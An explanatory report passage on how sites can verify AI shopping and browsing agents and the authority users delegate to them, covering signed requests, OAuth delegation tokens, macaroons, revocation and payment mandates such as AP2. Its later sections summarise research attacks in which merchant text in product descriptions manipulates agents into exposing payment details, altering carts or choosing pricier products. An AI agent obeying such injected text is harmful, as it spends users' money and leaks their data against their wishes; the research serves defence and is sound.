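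Kernel, which also rents out cloud browsers, already lets customers use their own keys. Its guide tells them to generate a key pair and build the private key into a browser extension that signs requests. One customer has its own entry, *AI browser agents for enterprise streaming platform automation via Kernel.sh cloud browsers*, in Cloudflare's directory. The customer's keys are at an address on Vercel's shared hosting that includes the word "staging", a term for test versions of sites. A rail company that found this address in its logs would have a stable name to allow or block, but would learn little about who was responsible.

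Customer-specific keys work well when the customer is also the principal, because the signature then identifies the organization that the agent works for. AWS gives the example of a financial company that automates its access to suppliers' online portals. The company could share its key directory with the suppliers, who could then admit its agents at up to 100 requests a minute, forbid them to create accounts and block all other signed agents.

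The customer in Ana's case would more likely be a travel company that rents cloud browsers and offers a booking agent to the public. With its own key, the company could distinguish its traffic from every other business's on the platform. But if Ana and the thief both had accounts with the company, it would sign both their requests.

Giving each person a key would tell users apart, but Meunier and Major advise against it because every site that Ana's agent visited could use her key to recognize and track her. They prefer keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service, and they leave authenticating human users out of the protocol.

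The protocol allows several signatures on one request. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent has its own web address and uses somebody else's cloud browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. If the rail company already knew the address of Ana's agent, it could notice that the thief's request lacked her agent's signature. But few passengers are likely to have a web address for their agent, and the rail company would first have to link that address to Ana's account. The two signatures also don't show that Alice's agent authorized the browser to act for it, or what Alice allowed her agent to do. Showing what Alice allowed would require a separate record of her permission.

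### Agents in the user's own browser

OpenAI's instructions for recognizing signed traffic cover its cloud browser, and Google is testing signatures with agents hosted on its own infrastructure. In both cases, the company can keep the private key on servers it controls. But an agent running in Ana's browser sends its requests from her laptop, so either the laptop needs a key or another machine has to sign them.

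If the operator put the same private key into every copy of its software, the thief could install the software and extract the key. He could then sign requests from any script, and they would look as genuine as Ana's. Backman and colleagues describe the secrecy of the signing key as a basic assumption of any such system. The operator could remove the public key from its directory, but every honest user's signatures would also stop verifying until the software updated.

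The operator could keep the key and have each local agent send its requests to a server for signing. This would delay every request and show the operator which pages Ana's agent visits. The server would also have to distinguish a genuine copy of the agent from the thief's script using his own subscription, which is much the same problem the rail company started with.

Giving each installation its own key limits the damage, since a thief who extracts the key from his own copy gets only that key. Lightpanda, which makes a browser for automated use, describes a design in which each running browser has its own cryptographic identity. If Ana's laptop had a lasting key, the rail company could treat an unfamiliar key on her account as a warning sign, though it might only mean that she had bought a new laptop. But the operator would have to vouch for millions of keys, and each one would allow the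 kind of tracking that Meunier and Major want to avoid.

Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, may be an exception because its developers designed it to run locally and Cloudflare included it among the first signed agents. Lee does not explain in the announcement where Goose keeps its private key.

Local agents therefore mostly remain outside the scheme. If Ana and the thief both use agents in their own copies of Chrome, the rail company will probably receive two unsigned requests, both labeled only as coming from an ordinary browser.

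## How can an agent prove that a particular person delegated a task to it?

An agent can show the site a delegation token, a signed statement that a principal allows a named agent to do certain things for a certain time. The token gives the rail company evidence of Ana's decision, which neither pointer movements nor an operator's signature can supply. Getting operators and websites to agree on one kind of token is harder than the cryptography, and turning what Ana wants into limits that a rail company's computer can check is harder still.

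### Borrowing the principal's login

Most browsing agents today use the user's own login. The rail company's log therefore shows that Ana searched for a train, chose a seat and paid, no matter who did it. If she later disputes the purchase, the company has no record that could settle the matter.

A shared login can cause harm even when everyone is honest. In an example from South and colleagues, a physician's agent signs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens all the patient's records, including a specialist's video. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard note that it did not use all the information. The physician overlooks the note. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitations, it could have asked for a human to review the video.

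Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a court can hold a principal responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider would think she had authorized, even if she hadn't. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how this doctrine will apply to AI agents. They argue that a site that can check an agent's authority has less need to rely on appearances.

### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework for giving an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. For example, a calendar service can use it to read a traveler's itinerary from an airline. The calendar service sends the traveler to an authorization server, where she logs in and approves the request. The server then issues an access token, which the calendar service presents to the airline. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends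 the same procedure for agents acting for users, so that an agent would never need its user's password.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues from January 2020, distinguishes two ways an access token can describe the agent's role, impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the agent receives some of Ana's rights and the site cannot distinguish it from her. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for Ana. Impersonation in this sense is not necessarily fraud, since Ana may have agreed to it and the token may be valid for only one use.

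The difference comes down to one entry, or claim, in the token.

| Claim | What it records | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub | Whose rights the token carries | Ana | Ana |
| act | Who is using them | (missing) | Ana's agent |
| aud | Where the token is valid | The rail company | The rail company |
| exp | When it expires | Friday | Friday |

To get a delegation token under this standard, the agent sends the authorization server one token that represents Ana and another that represents itself. If the agent sends only Ana's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even when it receives both, the server decides whether to name the agent in the new token.

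Ana's original token can also contain a may_act claim, which names in advance who may act for her. If the thief copied that token and tried to exchange it, the server could detect that his agent was not the one named, but only if it checked who was making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that a server that skips this check lets anyone with a stolen token trade it for others.

### Three tokens that connect Ana to her agent

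South and colleagues proposed a fuller arrangement in January 2025. It extends OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another.

1. Ana logs in to an OpenID provider, the service that confirms her identity to other sites. The provider signs an ID token that identifies her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the agent product does so automatically. The agent gets its own ID token, which contains a unique identifier and may describe what the agent can and cannot do.
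3. Ana signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for instance by including a hash of each, a short code calculated from its contents. She adds the agent's limits, an expiry time and an address where sites can check whether she has withdrawn her permission.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the rail company.

Ana's delegation token might contain the entries below. South and colleagues describe the kinds of information it should hold, but not this layout. The entries for the audience and the agent's key follow common OAuth practice.

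```
{
  "principal":     "Ana, user 5521 at id.example",
  "user_token":    "hash of Ana's ID token",
  "agent_token":   "hash of agent 7f3's ID token",
  "agent_key":     "hash of agent 7f3's public key",
  "audience":      "rail.example",
  "task":          "buy train ticket",
  "max_tickets":   1,
  "max_price_eur": 150,
  "expires":       "Friday 23:59",
  "revocation":    "id.example/status/481",
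  "signature":     "made with Ana's private key"
}
```

South and colleagues don't prescribe an order for the checks, but the rail company could sensibly go from the people involved to the details of the purchase:

1. Is Ana's ID token genuine, and does it belong to the rail account that the agent wants to use?
2. Is the agent's ID token genuine, and can the visitor prove that it holds the agent's private key?
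3. Did Ana sign the delegation token, and do its hashes match the other two tokens?
4. Is the delegation token meant for this company, still in date and not revoked?
5. Does the purchase stay within the limits?

The check that stops the thief depends on what he tries.

| What the thief's agent presents | Result |
|---|---|
| Three genuine tokens of his own | Fails check 1, because they don't belong to Ana's account |
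| Copies of Ana's three tokens | Fails check 2, because his agent lacks the private key |
| Ana's ID token, his agent's ID token and a delegation token he wrote himself | Fails check 3, because he cannot sign as Ana |
| Only Ana's password | No token to check |

In the last row, the thief can bypass delegation tokens as long as Ana's password is enough to buy a ticket. The tokens protect her account only if the rail company requires them for purchases by agents, or asks for some other proof when there is no token.

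The second check works only if "agent 7f3" refers to Ana's own running copy of the agent, with its own key, and not to an identity that all the operator's customers share. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) therefore proposes identifying the specific agent instance.

The third check works only if nobody else can sign as Ana. Few people manage signing keys themselves, so her phone or her provider would probably do it for her. A thief who got into her account with the provider could register his own agent and have the provider sign a delegation token for it, and the agent would pass all five checks. Signing through a provider moves the risk from Ana's many shop passwords to one login, which is an improvement only if that login is much harder to steal. Kasselman and colleagues recommend passkeys or another method that resists phishing, the use of fake sites to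 trick people into revealing their credentials.

South and colleagues acknowledge that the provider could also monitor Ana by tracking her agent's activity across many sites. Giving her a different pseudonym at each site would help, but it makes the system more complicated. She might also have to log in once for every service her agent uses, which they compare to setting up a new email program.

A browsing agent uses web pages built for people, which have nowhere to put a delegation token. South and colleagues suggest using robots.txt, a site's file of instructions for automated visitors, to direct agents to a separate interface that accepts credentials. The rail company would have to build that interface.

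### When one agent hires another

Ana's agent may pass part of the errand to a specialist booking agent, which may use a third agent to look for seats. Each needs some of Ana's authority, but none should get more than the agent that gave it the task has.

Macaroons are tokens designed for this. Any holder can add a restriction, but nobody can remove one that an earlier holder added. Macaroons use a keyed hash, written here as H(key, text), which turns a key and a text into a short code. The code is easy to compute with the key and practically impossible to compute without it, and nobody can work out the key from the code.

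Suppose the rail company issues the macaroon itself after Ana approves the errand. The company has a secret key K and calculates two codes:

c₀ = H(K, "token 481")

c₁ = H(c₀, "one ticket, at most €150, until Friday")

It gives Ana's agent the token number, the restriction and c₁. It does not hand out K or c₀.

In the first step of the chain, Ana's agent hires the booking agent and adds a tighter restriction, using the code it received as the key:

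c₂ = H(c₁, "at most €120, until Thursday")

It passes on the token number, both restrictions and c₂, but not c₁. In the second step, the booking agent hires the seat finder:

c₃ = H(c₂, "view seats only")

The seat finder receives the token number, all three restrictions and c₃. When it sends a request, the rail company starts from K, recalculates the codes in order and compares the last one with c₃. If they match, the company applies every restriction on the list.

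To buy a ticket, the seat finder would have to delete "view seats only" and present c₂, which it never received and cannot calculate from c₃. It could add a fourth line, "at most €500", and calculate a valid c₄, but this would not give it any more authority because the company would still apply the other three lines.

Agents can narrow a macaroon without contacting the rail company, which helps when one agent delegates to many others. But only someone with K can check it, so this version suits a token the company issues for its own site. Similar tokens use public-key signatures instead, so any site can check the chain.

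Narrowing a macaroon's permissions also doesn't divide its budget among the agents that receive it. Ana's agent could give the same macaroon to two booking agents, and each could buy a ticket for €120. To prevent this, the rail company has to record when someone uses token 481. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps this kind of record of history and spending. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, so two simultaneous purchases would need special handling.

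Token exchange is another way to build a chain. Each agent asks an authorization server for a new token, and the server records the earlier agents inside the act claim. The seat finder would be outermost, with the booking agent nested inside it and Ana's agent inside that. Jones and colleagues require a site to base its decision only on the current agent and the token's main claims. The earlier agents are listed only for information, so the rail company isn't allowed to refuse the seat finder just because it distrusts the booking agent.

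The standard also leaves the server responsible for making each new token narrower than the last. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of the delegation chain that sites can check cryptographically, to stop an agent from gaining permissions along the way.

In practice, hired agents may not get their own tokens. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which hired agents use the credentials of the agent that launched them, so every request to a site appears to come from that agent. Ana's shared login created the same problem, but here the shared credentials belong to her agent.

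### Copied tokens and cancelled errands

A macaroon, like an ordinary access token, is a bearer token unless it is tied to a key. With a key-bound token, the agent signs a fresh proof for each request. In one format that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the proof contains the destination, a unique number, a hash of the agent's credential and an expiry time, so a copied proof soon expires.

The drawback is that every agent needs its own key and somewhere safe to keep it. Ana's agent can't pass its token to the booking agent, which has to get a token tied to its own key. Some systems tie the credential to the encrypted connection instead, but that fails if the rail company uses a filtering service such as Cloudflare, because the agent's connection ends at that service. Kasselman and colleagues also insist that the language model must never have access to the credentials. If the harness keeps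 them, a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them, although it might still make the agent misuse them.

If Ana cancels the errand on Wednesday but the message never reaches her agent, the agent can still use a token that is valid until Friday. Key binding doesn't prevent this. Someone has to check whether she has withdrawn the token.

One solution is to issue tokens that last an hour and renew them automatically. If Ana cancels with the provider, the provider stops renewing, and her agent loses its authority within the hour. Kasselman and colleagues see short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. But a three-day errand needs about 72 renewals, and an agent that can't reach the provider has to stop working even though Ana still wants the ticket.

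The rail company could instead ask the provider about the token just before taking payment. This detects a cancellation made a minute earlier, but it delays the purchase and reveals to the provider where Ana is shopping. The company must also decide what to do if the provider doesn't answer. A status list publishes the state of many tokens together, so a site can download it without revealing which token it is checking, but the list may be slightly out of date by the time the site uses it. The provider could also send a notice to every subscribed site, which is fast, but the provider and the site must set this up beforehand.

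A short-lived token for browsing and a direct check at payment would probably be enough for buying a train ticket. The delay from the direct check matters little because it happens only once, when a mistake would cost money.

Chains make cancellation harder. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event, so withdrawing the first token does not automatically withdraw the tokens that agents obtained with it. If Ana cancelled her agent's token on Wednesday, the booking agent's token might still work until Thursday. Macaroons are easier to cancel because every narrowed copy carries the number 481, so the rail company can block them all at once. If an agent works for several people, Ana's cancellation should remove only the authority that came from her. Zhou and Zhang describe the VERA design, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission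 remains valid.

A token can also leak as it passes between the rail company's own systems. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds an access token in a log file and uses it for a new transaction with a higher amount. They recommend exchanging the access token on arrival for a transaction token. This is valid only for the particular purchase, so an attacker who finds it cannot change a €90 purchase to €900.

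### Where the standards stand

The relevant standards have been available for years, but there is still no agreed way to combine them for agents. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, wrote a draft that aims to combine existing standards rather than invent new ones. One of them argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that no standards are missing and that the gap is in assembling them. By September 2026, the IETF group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the draft and was continuing it under a new name.

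George Fletcher argued at a June 1 meeting of the IETF's OAuth group that agents need a more capable way of expressing delegation than the sub and act claims, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Dick Hardt went further and said that OAuth lacks the right foundation. At the WIMSE meeting in July, one participant opposed adopting the draft because he thought it confused its definitions.

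The drafts put the agent's name in different places. Kasselman and colleagues use a claim called client_id, while Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, uses act. A rail company that accepted tokens from several operators might have to check both. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says the existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone, and proposes one.

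There are also too many proposals for anyone to follow. Fletcher had counted 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on delegation, and had used Claude to sort through them. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) would have added user authorization for AI agents, but it expired in February 2026. The OAuth group's new charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (IETF, 2026), was approved three days after the June meeting and makes delegation to automated agents an official part of the group's work. At that meeting, Kasselman distinguished quick improvements to existing systems from infrastructure changes that could take nearly a decade.

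The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has mostly helped to define the problem. Its *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* prepared a white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), but leaves protocol writing to other groups. One of those groups approved two drafts in June 2026 (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The first covers requests that a system cannot allow until a condition is met, such as a person's approval, and the second covers permission to use particular tools.

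There is very little evidence from working systems. Hardt told the June meeting that AAuth, a new protocol for agents, had three deployments and four more on the way. No published study appears to measure delegation tokens at a real shop, so it is unknown how often authorized agents would fail the checks or how much fraud they would prevent.

### Can a plain-language task become a list of permissions?

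The example token works because Ana's errand is simple, and a computer can compare a fare with €150. If she had written, "Get me to my sister's by Friday evening, but nothing silly," the computer would have to interpret what she meant by "nothing silly" before it could check an itinerary.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it chooses to do the task. Zhou and Zhang point out that different ways to reach the same goal can involve different services, and that the agent may discover the best one only after it starts. If a strike cancels the direct train, Ana's agent may need a bus ticket from another company, which her token does not allow it to buy. She could have approved any form of transport from any seller, but then the token would have done much less to limit mistakes.

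South and colleagues propose having a language model translate the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews. Ordinary software enforces the rules, so a model cannot break them even if it misunderstands a later instruction. The researchers consider this more reliable for restricting resources, such as a folder or an account, than for restricting tasks. It is easy to check whether an agent opened a forbidden folder and much harder to check whether it drafted a good financial report.

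The translation can still go wrong. A person may miss an error in a long list of rules, and someone who receives too many requests for approval may start approving them without reading them. Rules also become outdated as new folders or services appear. South and colleagues leave testing the accuracy of the translation to future work, and Kasselman and colleagues exclude it from their draft.

An agent can also plan first and then ask for the permissions that the plan requires. Zhou and Zhang cite a system called MiniScope that does this. If the plan changes, the agent can ask again, for instance through a message to Ana's phone. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a "yes" in the agent's chat window is not enough, because the site can verify an approval only if it goes through the authorization server. They add that the existing protocol for messages like the one to Ana's phone isn't well suited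 to approvals in the middle of a task.

The site also has to understand the permissions. In OAuth, each service defines its own scopes, which are short labels such as "email" or "profile". These labels have no obvious place for a €150 limit, and the rail company's label for a ticket may mean something else to a theater. Shared definitions are most realistic for common actions such as payments, where many sites need the same few limits.

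The objection is a good reason not to expect a token to capture everything Ana wants, but a token can still protect her from the thief. Even one that named only Ana, her agent, the rail company and Friday would stop him from using a copy. Her own agent could still book the wrong day, because she never gave the company a date to check.

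## What do verifiable credentials and signed payment mandates add?

A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims that its holder can show to a company with no connection to the issuer's login system. A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay, and the newest mandates tie that permission to a single purchase. Together, they could give the rail company good evidence that Ana authorized her ticket, but the signatures would not show that it was the ticket she wanted. As of August 2026, researchers could find no complete public system running the scheme with the most detailed mandates.

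### How a verifiable credential works

A verifiable credential involves an issuer, a holder and a verifier. For example, Ana's bank could be the issuer, the wallet app on her phone the holder and the rail company the verifier.

1. The wallet creates a key pair and keeps the private key on the phone.
2. The bank confirms that it is dealing with Ana. It then signs a set of claims about her card, together with the wallet's public key.
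3. When the rail company wants proof, it sends the wallet a nonce.
4. The wallet sends the credential and uses its private key to sign the nonce and the company's name.
5. The company checks the bank's signature with the bank's public key, and the wallet's signature with the public key in the credential.

As with a key-bound token, a copy is useless to a thief who lacks the private key.

An ordinary delegation token usually works only at sites that already deal with the authorization server that issued it. The rail company needs only the bank's public key to check Ana's credential, so it doesn't need an account at the bank or have to contact it during the purchase. With a saved copy of the key, it can check the credential offline. Some signed delegation tokens can also be checked this way, so much of the advantage comes from a shared format that banks, wallets and shops can all use. The company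 still has to decide whether to trust the bank as an issuer.

### Showing one claim and hiding the rest

Ana's credential may contain more than the rail company needs to know. Selective disclosure lets her wallet reveal some claims and hide the others. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a format for this called SD-JWT. For each claim, the bank picks a random value, called a salt, and calculates a hash:

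d = H(salt, name of the claim, value)

The bank signs the list of hashes instead of the claims, and gives the wallet the salts and values separately. To reveal the last four digits of the card, the wallet sends the rail company those digits and their salt. The company recalculates the hash and looks for it in the signed list.

In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a card credential contains four hashes, one for each claim. The wallet reveals the last four digits, the card network and the credential's ID, and the merchant sees only the hash of the fourth claim. Each hash includes a salt, a random value without which a merchant could recover hidden card digits by hashing all 10,000 possibilities and comparing the results.

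Selective disclosure doesn't make Ana anonymous. If her wallet shows the same credential to two sites, both receive the same bank signature and could use it to work out that they have the same customer. The bank can reduce this risk by issuing several copies with different salts and keys, so that the wallet uses each one only once.

### How a status list announces revocation

If Ana loses her phone, the bank has to tell verifiers to stop accepting the credential on it. It can do this with a status list, a long row of bits in which every credential has its own position. Ana's might be number 481. A 0 at that position means the credential is valid, and a 1 means the bank has revoked it. The bank signs the whole list and publishes it online.

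The rail company downloads the list and reads position 481. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard requires these lists to have at least 131,072 positions, to keep the bank from learning which customer the company is checking. A list of that length is only 16 kilobytes before compression.

Because a saved list can be out of date, offline checking works better for the signature than for revocation.

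### Ana's ticket under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate tells the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate tells the companies handling the payment what it may spend. Either can be open, meaning that it sets limits in advance, or closed, meaning that it approves one finished cart. If Ana is present at checkout, she sees the ticket and signs the closed mandates herself. If she wants the agent to buy the ticket while she is at work, the purchase goes as follows:

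1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which lists the rail company and the acceptable tickets, and an open payment mandate with a €150 limit. Both contain the agent's public key and expire on Friday.
2. Ana sees the drafts on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the surface signs them with her key.
3. The agent puts a €90 ticket in the cart. The rail company signs the checkout, which records the ticket and its price.
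4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this purchase and signs both with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the company that runs Ana's digital wallet. The provider checks the limits and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the rail company, which checks them against the checkout it signed.
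7. The rail company's payment processor checks the payment mandates and takes the €90.
8. The rail company and the processor each sign a receipt.

Hashes link these documents to one another.

| Document | Who signs it | Whose hash it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Ana | – |
| Open payment mandate | Ana | Open checkout mandate |
| Checkout | Rail company | – |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Checkout; open checkout mandate |
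| Closed payment mandate | Agent | Checkout; open payment mandate |
| Checkout receipt | Rail company | Closed checkout mandate |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Closed payment mandate |

If someone changes the price in the checkout from €90 to €190, the checkout's hash changes and neither closed mandate matches it any longer. For the same reason, a thief who steals a closed payment mandate cannot use it for a different ticket. A thief who steals an open mandate also needs the agent's private key to use it.

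If the list of acceptable tickets names only trains that run on the right day, the rail company can refuse to sell the agent a ticket for the wrong day, a mistake that Ana's simpler delegation token allowed. But the list must name particular products, so it still can't include an instruction like "nothing silly". A merchant that cannot check a restriction returns an error, and the agent can then ask Ana to approve the purchase herself.

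AP2 also limits what each company learns. The €150 ceiling is in the payment mandate, so the credential provider enforces it and the rail company doesn't need to see it unless it processes its own payments. This helps Ana, because a seller who knew her limit might raise the price to match. The credential provider learns that she is paying the rail company €90, but not which train she is taking. If Ana had also approved a bus company, her agent could use selective disclosure to hide that entry from the rail company.

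If Ana later disputes the payment, the mandates and receipts show what she approved, what the company offered and what the agent bought. That is much better evidence than the log of a shared login. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lets others decide how to use the evidence and who bears the loss.

A mandate may remain valid after Ana cancels the errand, just as a delegation token can, because AP2's documentation defines no status list for mandates. It does recommend that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and that agents give users a way to manage active ones.

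### Whose signature is it?

Ana's signature in step 2 can come from a wallet that holds a credential from her bank. The wallet signs the mandates as part of presenting that credential. She can authorize many agents this way, and merchants don't need to know the companies that make them.

AP2 also lets the agent's provider show Ana the drafts, get her consent and sign with the provider's own key. This is simpler to set up, but merchants have to trust each provider separately, and the signature proves only that the provider vouches for its user's consent. The documentation's example of such a mandate names the provider but not the user.

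The difference matters if the thief tries to buy a ticket with Ana's card. He can't sign with the key in her wallet, but he can open his own account with a trusted agent provider, approve a mandate himself and get a genuine signature. The credential provider then has to notice that the card isn't his. AP2 lets a merchant act as the credential provider for cards it has on file, as the rail company does for Ana's. The thief can still buy the ticket if the company lets anyone with her password use that card.

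AP2 does little to identify the agent itself. Its designers wanted to limit what agents can do without having to trust them, so they left merchants and the surrounding shopping protocol to control which agents are admitted.

### Using the same mandate twice

Replays can happen by accident. If the rail company's confirmation gets lost, Ana's agent may assume the purchase failed and send the same mandate again. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied this problem at eBay, using AP2 as it stood before version 0.2. The protocol required companies to check a mandate's signature and expiry time, but not to keep track of which mandates they had already accepted. It also didn't require a strict check, at the moment of payment, that the mandate was for that merchant, which matters when many merchants share a payment processor. An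 attacker who found a mandate in a debugging log might therefore be able to use it with another merchant.

Lan and colleagues propose a verifier that sits between the agent and the merchant and adds two checks. One is for context. The signed mandate contains the hash

H(task, agent, merchant, permitted action)

and the verifier recalculates it from the request it receives. If the thief sends Ana's mandate to another merchant, the two hashes differ and the verifier rejects the request.

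The other check makes each mandate single-use. The mandate contains a nonce, and the verifier looks up whether it has been used and records it in one indivisible step. This prevents two copies that arrive at the same moment from both being accepted.

The researchers tested the checks separately and together in a simulation.

| What the verifier checks | Same mandate sent again | Mandate moved to another task or merchant |
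|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Accepted | Accepted |
| The same, plus the nonce | Stopped | Accepted |
| The same, plus the context | Accepted | Stopped |
| All of these | Stopped | Stopped |

The complete verifier stopped all of the attacks and the basic one stopped none. This was largely expected, because the attacks consisted of exactly the kinds of reuse that the new checks forbid. The more useful findings are that neither check can replace the other and that both take little time. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, most of it for the signature check, which any system would need.

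The proposed verifier stores each nonce for 60 seconds and rejects mandates older than that, so it needs little memory. This works for a closed mandate, which the agent signs just before paying, but it would not work for Ana's open mandate, which has to last until Friday.

Version 0.2 of AP2 closes much of this gap by tying each closed mandate to one signed checkout. The agent must wait for a receipt rejecting the first attempt before it signs another closed mandate under the same open mandate, to prevent a second purchase. AP2's documentation requires the agent to protect these receipts from tampering by its language model, and suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent signs it. Credential providers and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. Ana's protection against buying two tickets therefore depends partly on her agent's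 software.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose moving that protection to the point of payment. Their system sets aside part of the user's budget before it issues a single-use credential for one exact transaction, so two agents cannot both spend the same €150. The paper comes from ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software, and it describes a design rather than an experiment.

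### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

Mandates protect a purchase after someone signs it, so an attacker can try to influence what the agent puts in them. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit examined version 0.2. They cataloged 48 threats and rated eight high-risk. Eight outside experts then scored a sample of 25 threats, and their scores gave the original severity level in 111 of 120 cases.

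The researchers demonstrated all eight high-risk threats in five attacks. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims on the product page that the purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom", and the agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees the higher limit, accepts the explanation and signs. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. The attack works only if a bad software update has already weakened the agent's check for such changes.

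Another attack uses a stolen card, as Ana's thief does. Banks often ask for extra proof, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone, when a payment looks risky. In Google's sample code, the shopping agent supplies risk information used in deciding whether to ask for this proof. A fraudster who controls his own agent can report a low risk and claim that the cardholder has already passed the check. According to the documentation, the trusted surface should collect this information, and Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting it only with a signature from an authorized source.

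In a third attack, the agent connects to an address that differs from the correct one by one character and falls back to the old version of AP2, which lacks the new protection against replays.

Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. Their attacks show what can go wrong with particular design choices, but not how many companies will make them.

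*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measured how often a dishonest merchant could mislead an agent with text in a product description. The tests used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run by default.

| What the merchant's text gets the agent to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment details | 90% |
| Build a cart that differs from what the user saw | 56% |
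| Choose a more expensive product | 73.3% |

The text in the last attack makes a factual claim, for example about stock, and gives no instructions. A rail company could do the same by writing that the €90 train is almost full, so that Ana's agent picks one for €140. Both fares are under her limit and the checkout matches what the company offered, so every signature is valid. The attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested. It worked on a model from another company only 1.2% of the time, so training can apparently help, but a merchant or bank can't choose which model Ana's agent uses.

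The researchers also built a defense that ties each request for payment details to the current user and compares the cart with the products on display. It stopped the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. For the third, it could only ask the user to confirm spending that she had not clearly approved.

AP2's designers consider preventing prompt injection infeasible and rely on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. That works only if someone sets the limits. Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present left these limits empty, although its sample for unattended purchases did set a maximum amount and a list of permitted sellers.

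### What merchants learn from other payment schemes

Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe have each published their own scheme for agent payments. The table compares what the merchant learns under each.

| Scheme | Who the agent is | What the user allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Mostly no |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Yes | With the Verifiable Intent add-on |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Yes, the shopping platform | Only through limits on the payment token |
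| AP2 | Left to other systems | Yes |

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, builds on signed web requests. The merchant learns that Visa recognizes the agent and whether the agent is there to browse or pay. The agent can also send signed information about its customer, which could help the rail company notice that the person behind the thief's agent isn't Ana. But the protocol has no equivalent of an open mandate in which Ana sets and signs limits.

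Mastercard registers agents for Agent Pay and gives each one card tokens that only it can use. A separate Mastercard system, Verifiable Intent, records what the user authorized. Louck and colleagues describe it as proof for settling disputes after a purchase, not a way to prevent a bad purchase.

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a platform such as ChatGPT sends the merchant the order and a payment token, which only one seller can charge, up to a maximum amount and within a set time. The token doesn't contain the user's signature, so the merchant has to trust the platform's claim that the user approved the purchase.

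The rail company could combine these schemes, using Visa's signature to recognize the agent and an AP2 mandate to check Ana's permission. The signature alone would leave the company with the same problem as Web Bot Auth, since Visa may recognize the thief's agent too.

### What is in use in late 2026

Visa's agent payments are live, but on a small scale. In October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Hobart-Williams reported from Visa's earnings call that purchases by AI agents remained low, though payments between businesses showed promise (*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026). In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify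 AI Agents*, 2026).

Many banks and payment companies are still testing agent payments. On November 18, Visa began the second phase of its Agentic Ready program in Asia and the Pacific with more than 50 partners, including Stripe and Adyen, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026). They are testing the payments in live shops, partly to establish how a merchant should identify a trustworthy agent. More partners will join during 2027. Visa plans a similar expansion in Europe, to merchants and the companies that process their payments (IT Finanzmagazin, *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister*, 2026).

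Mastercard's Agent Pay and the Agentic Commerce Protocol handled their first live purchases in 2025. AP2 has a detailed specification and working sample code, and FIDO's working groups are turning it into a standard. But Google's public code covers only part of the protocol, as Aviv and colleagues point out, so tests of AP2 have so far been in laboratories rather than at real shops.

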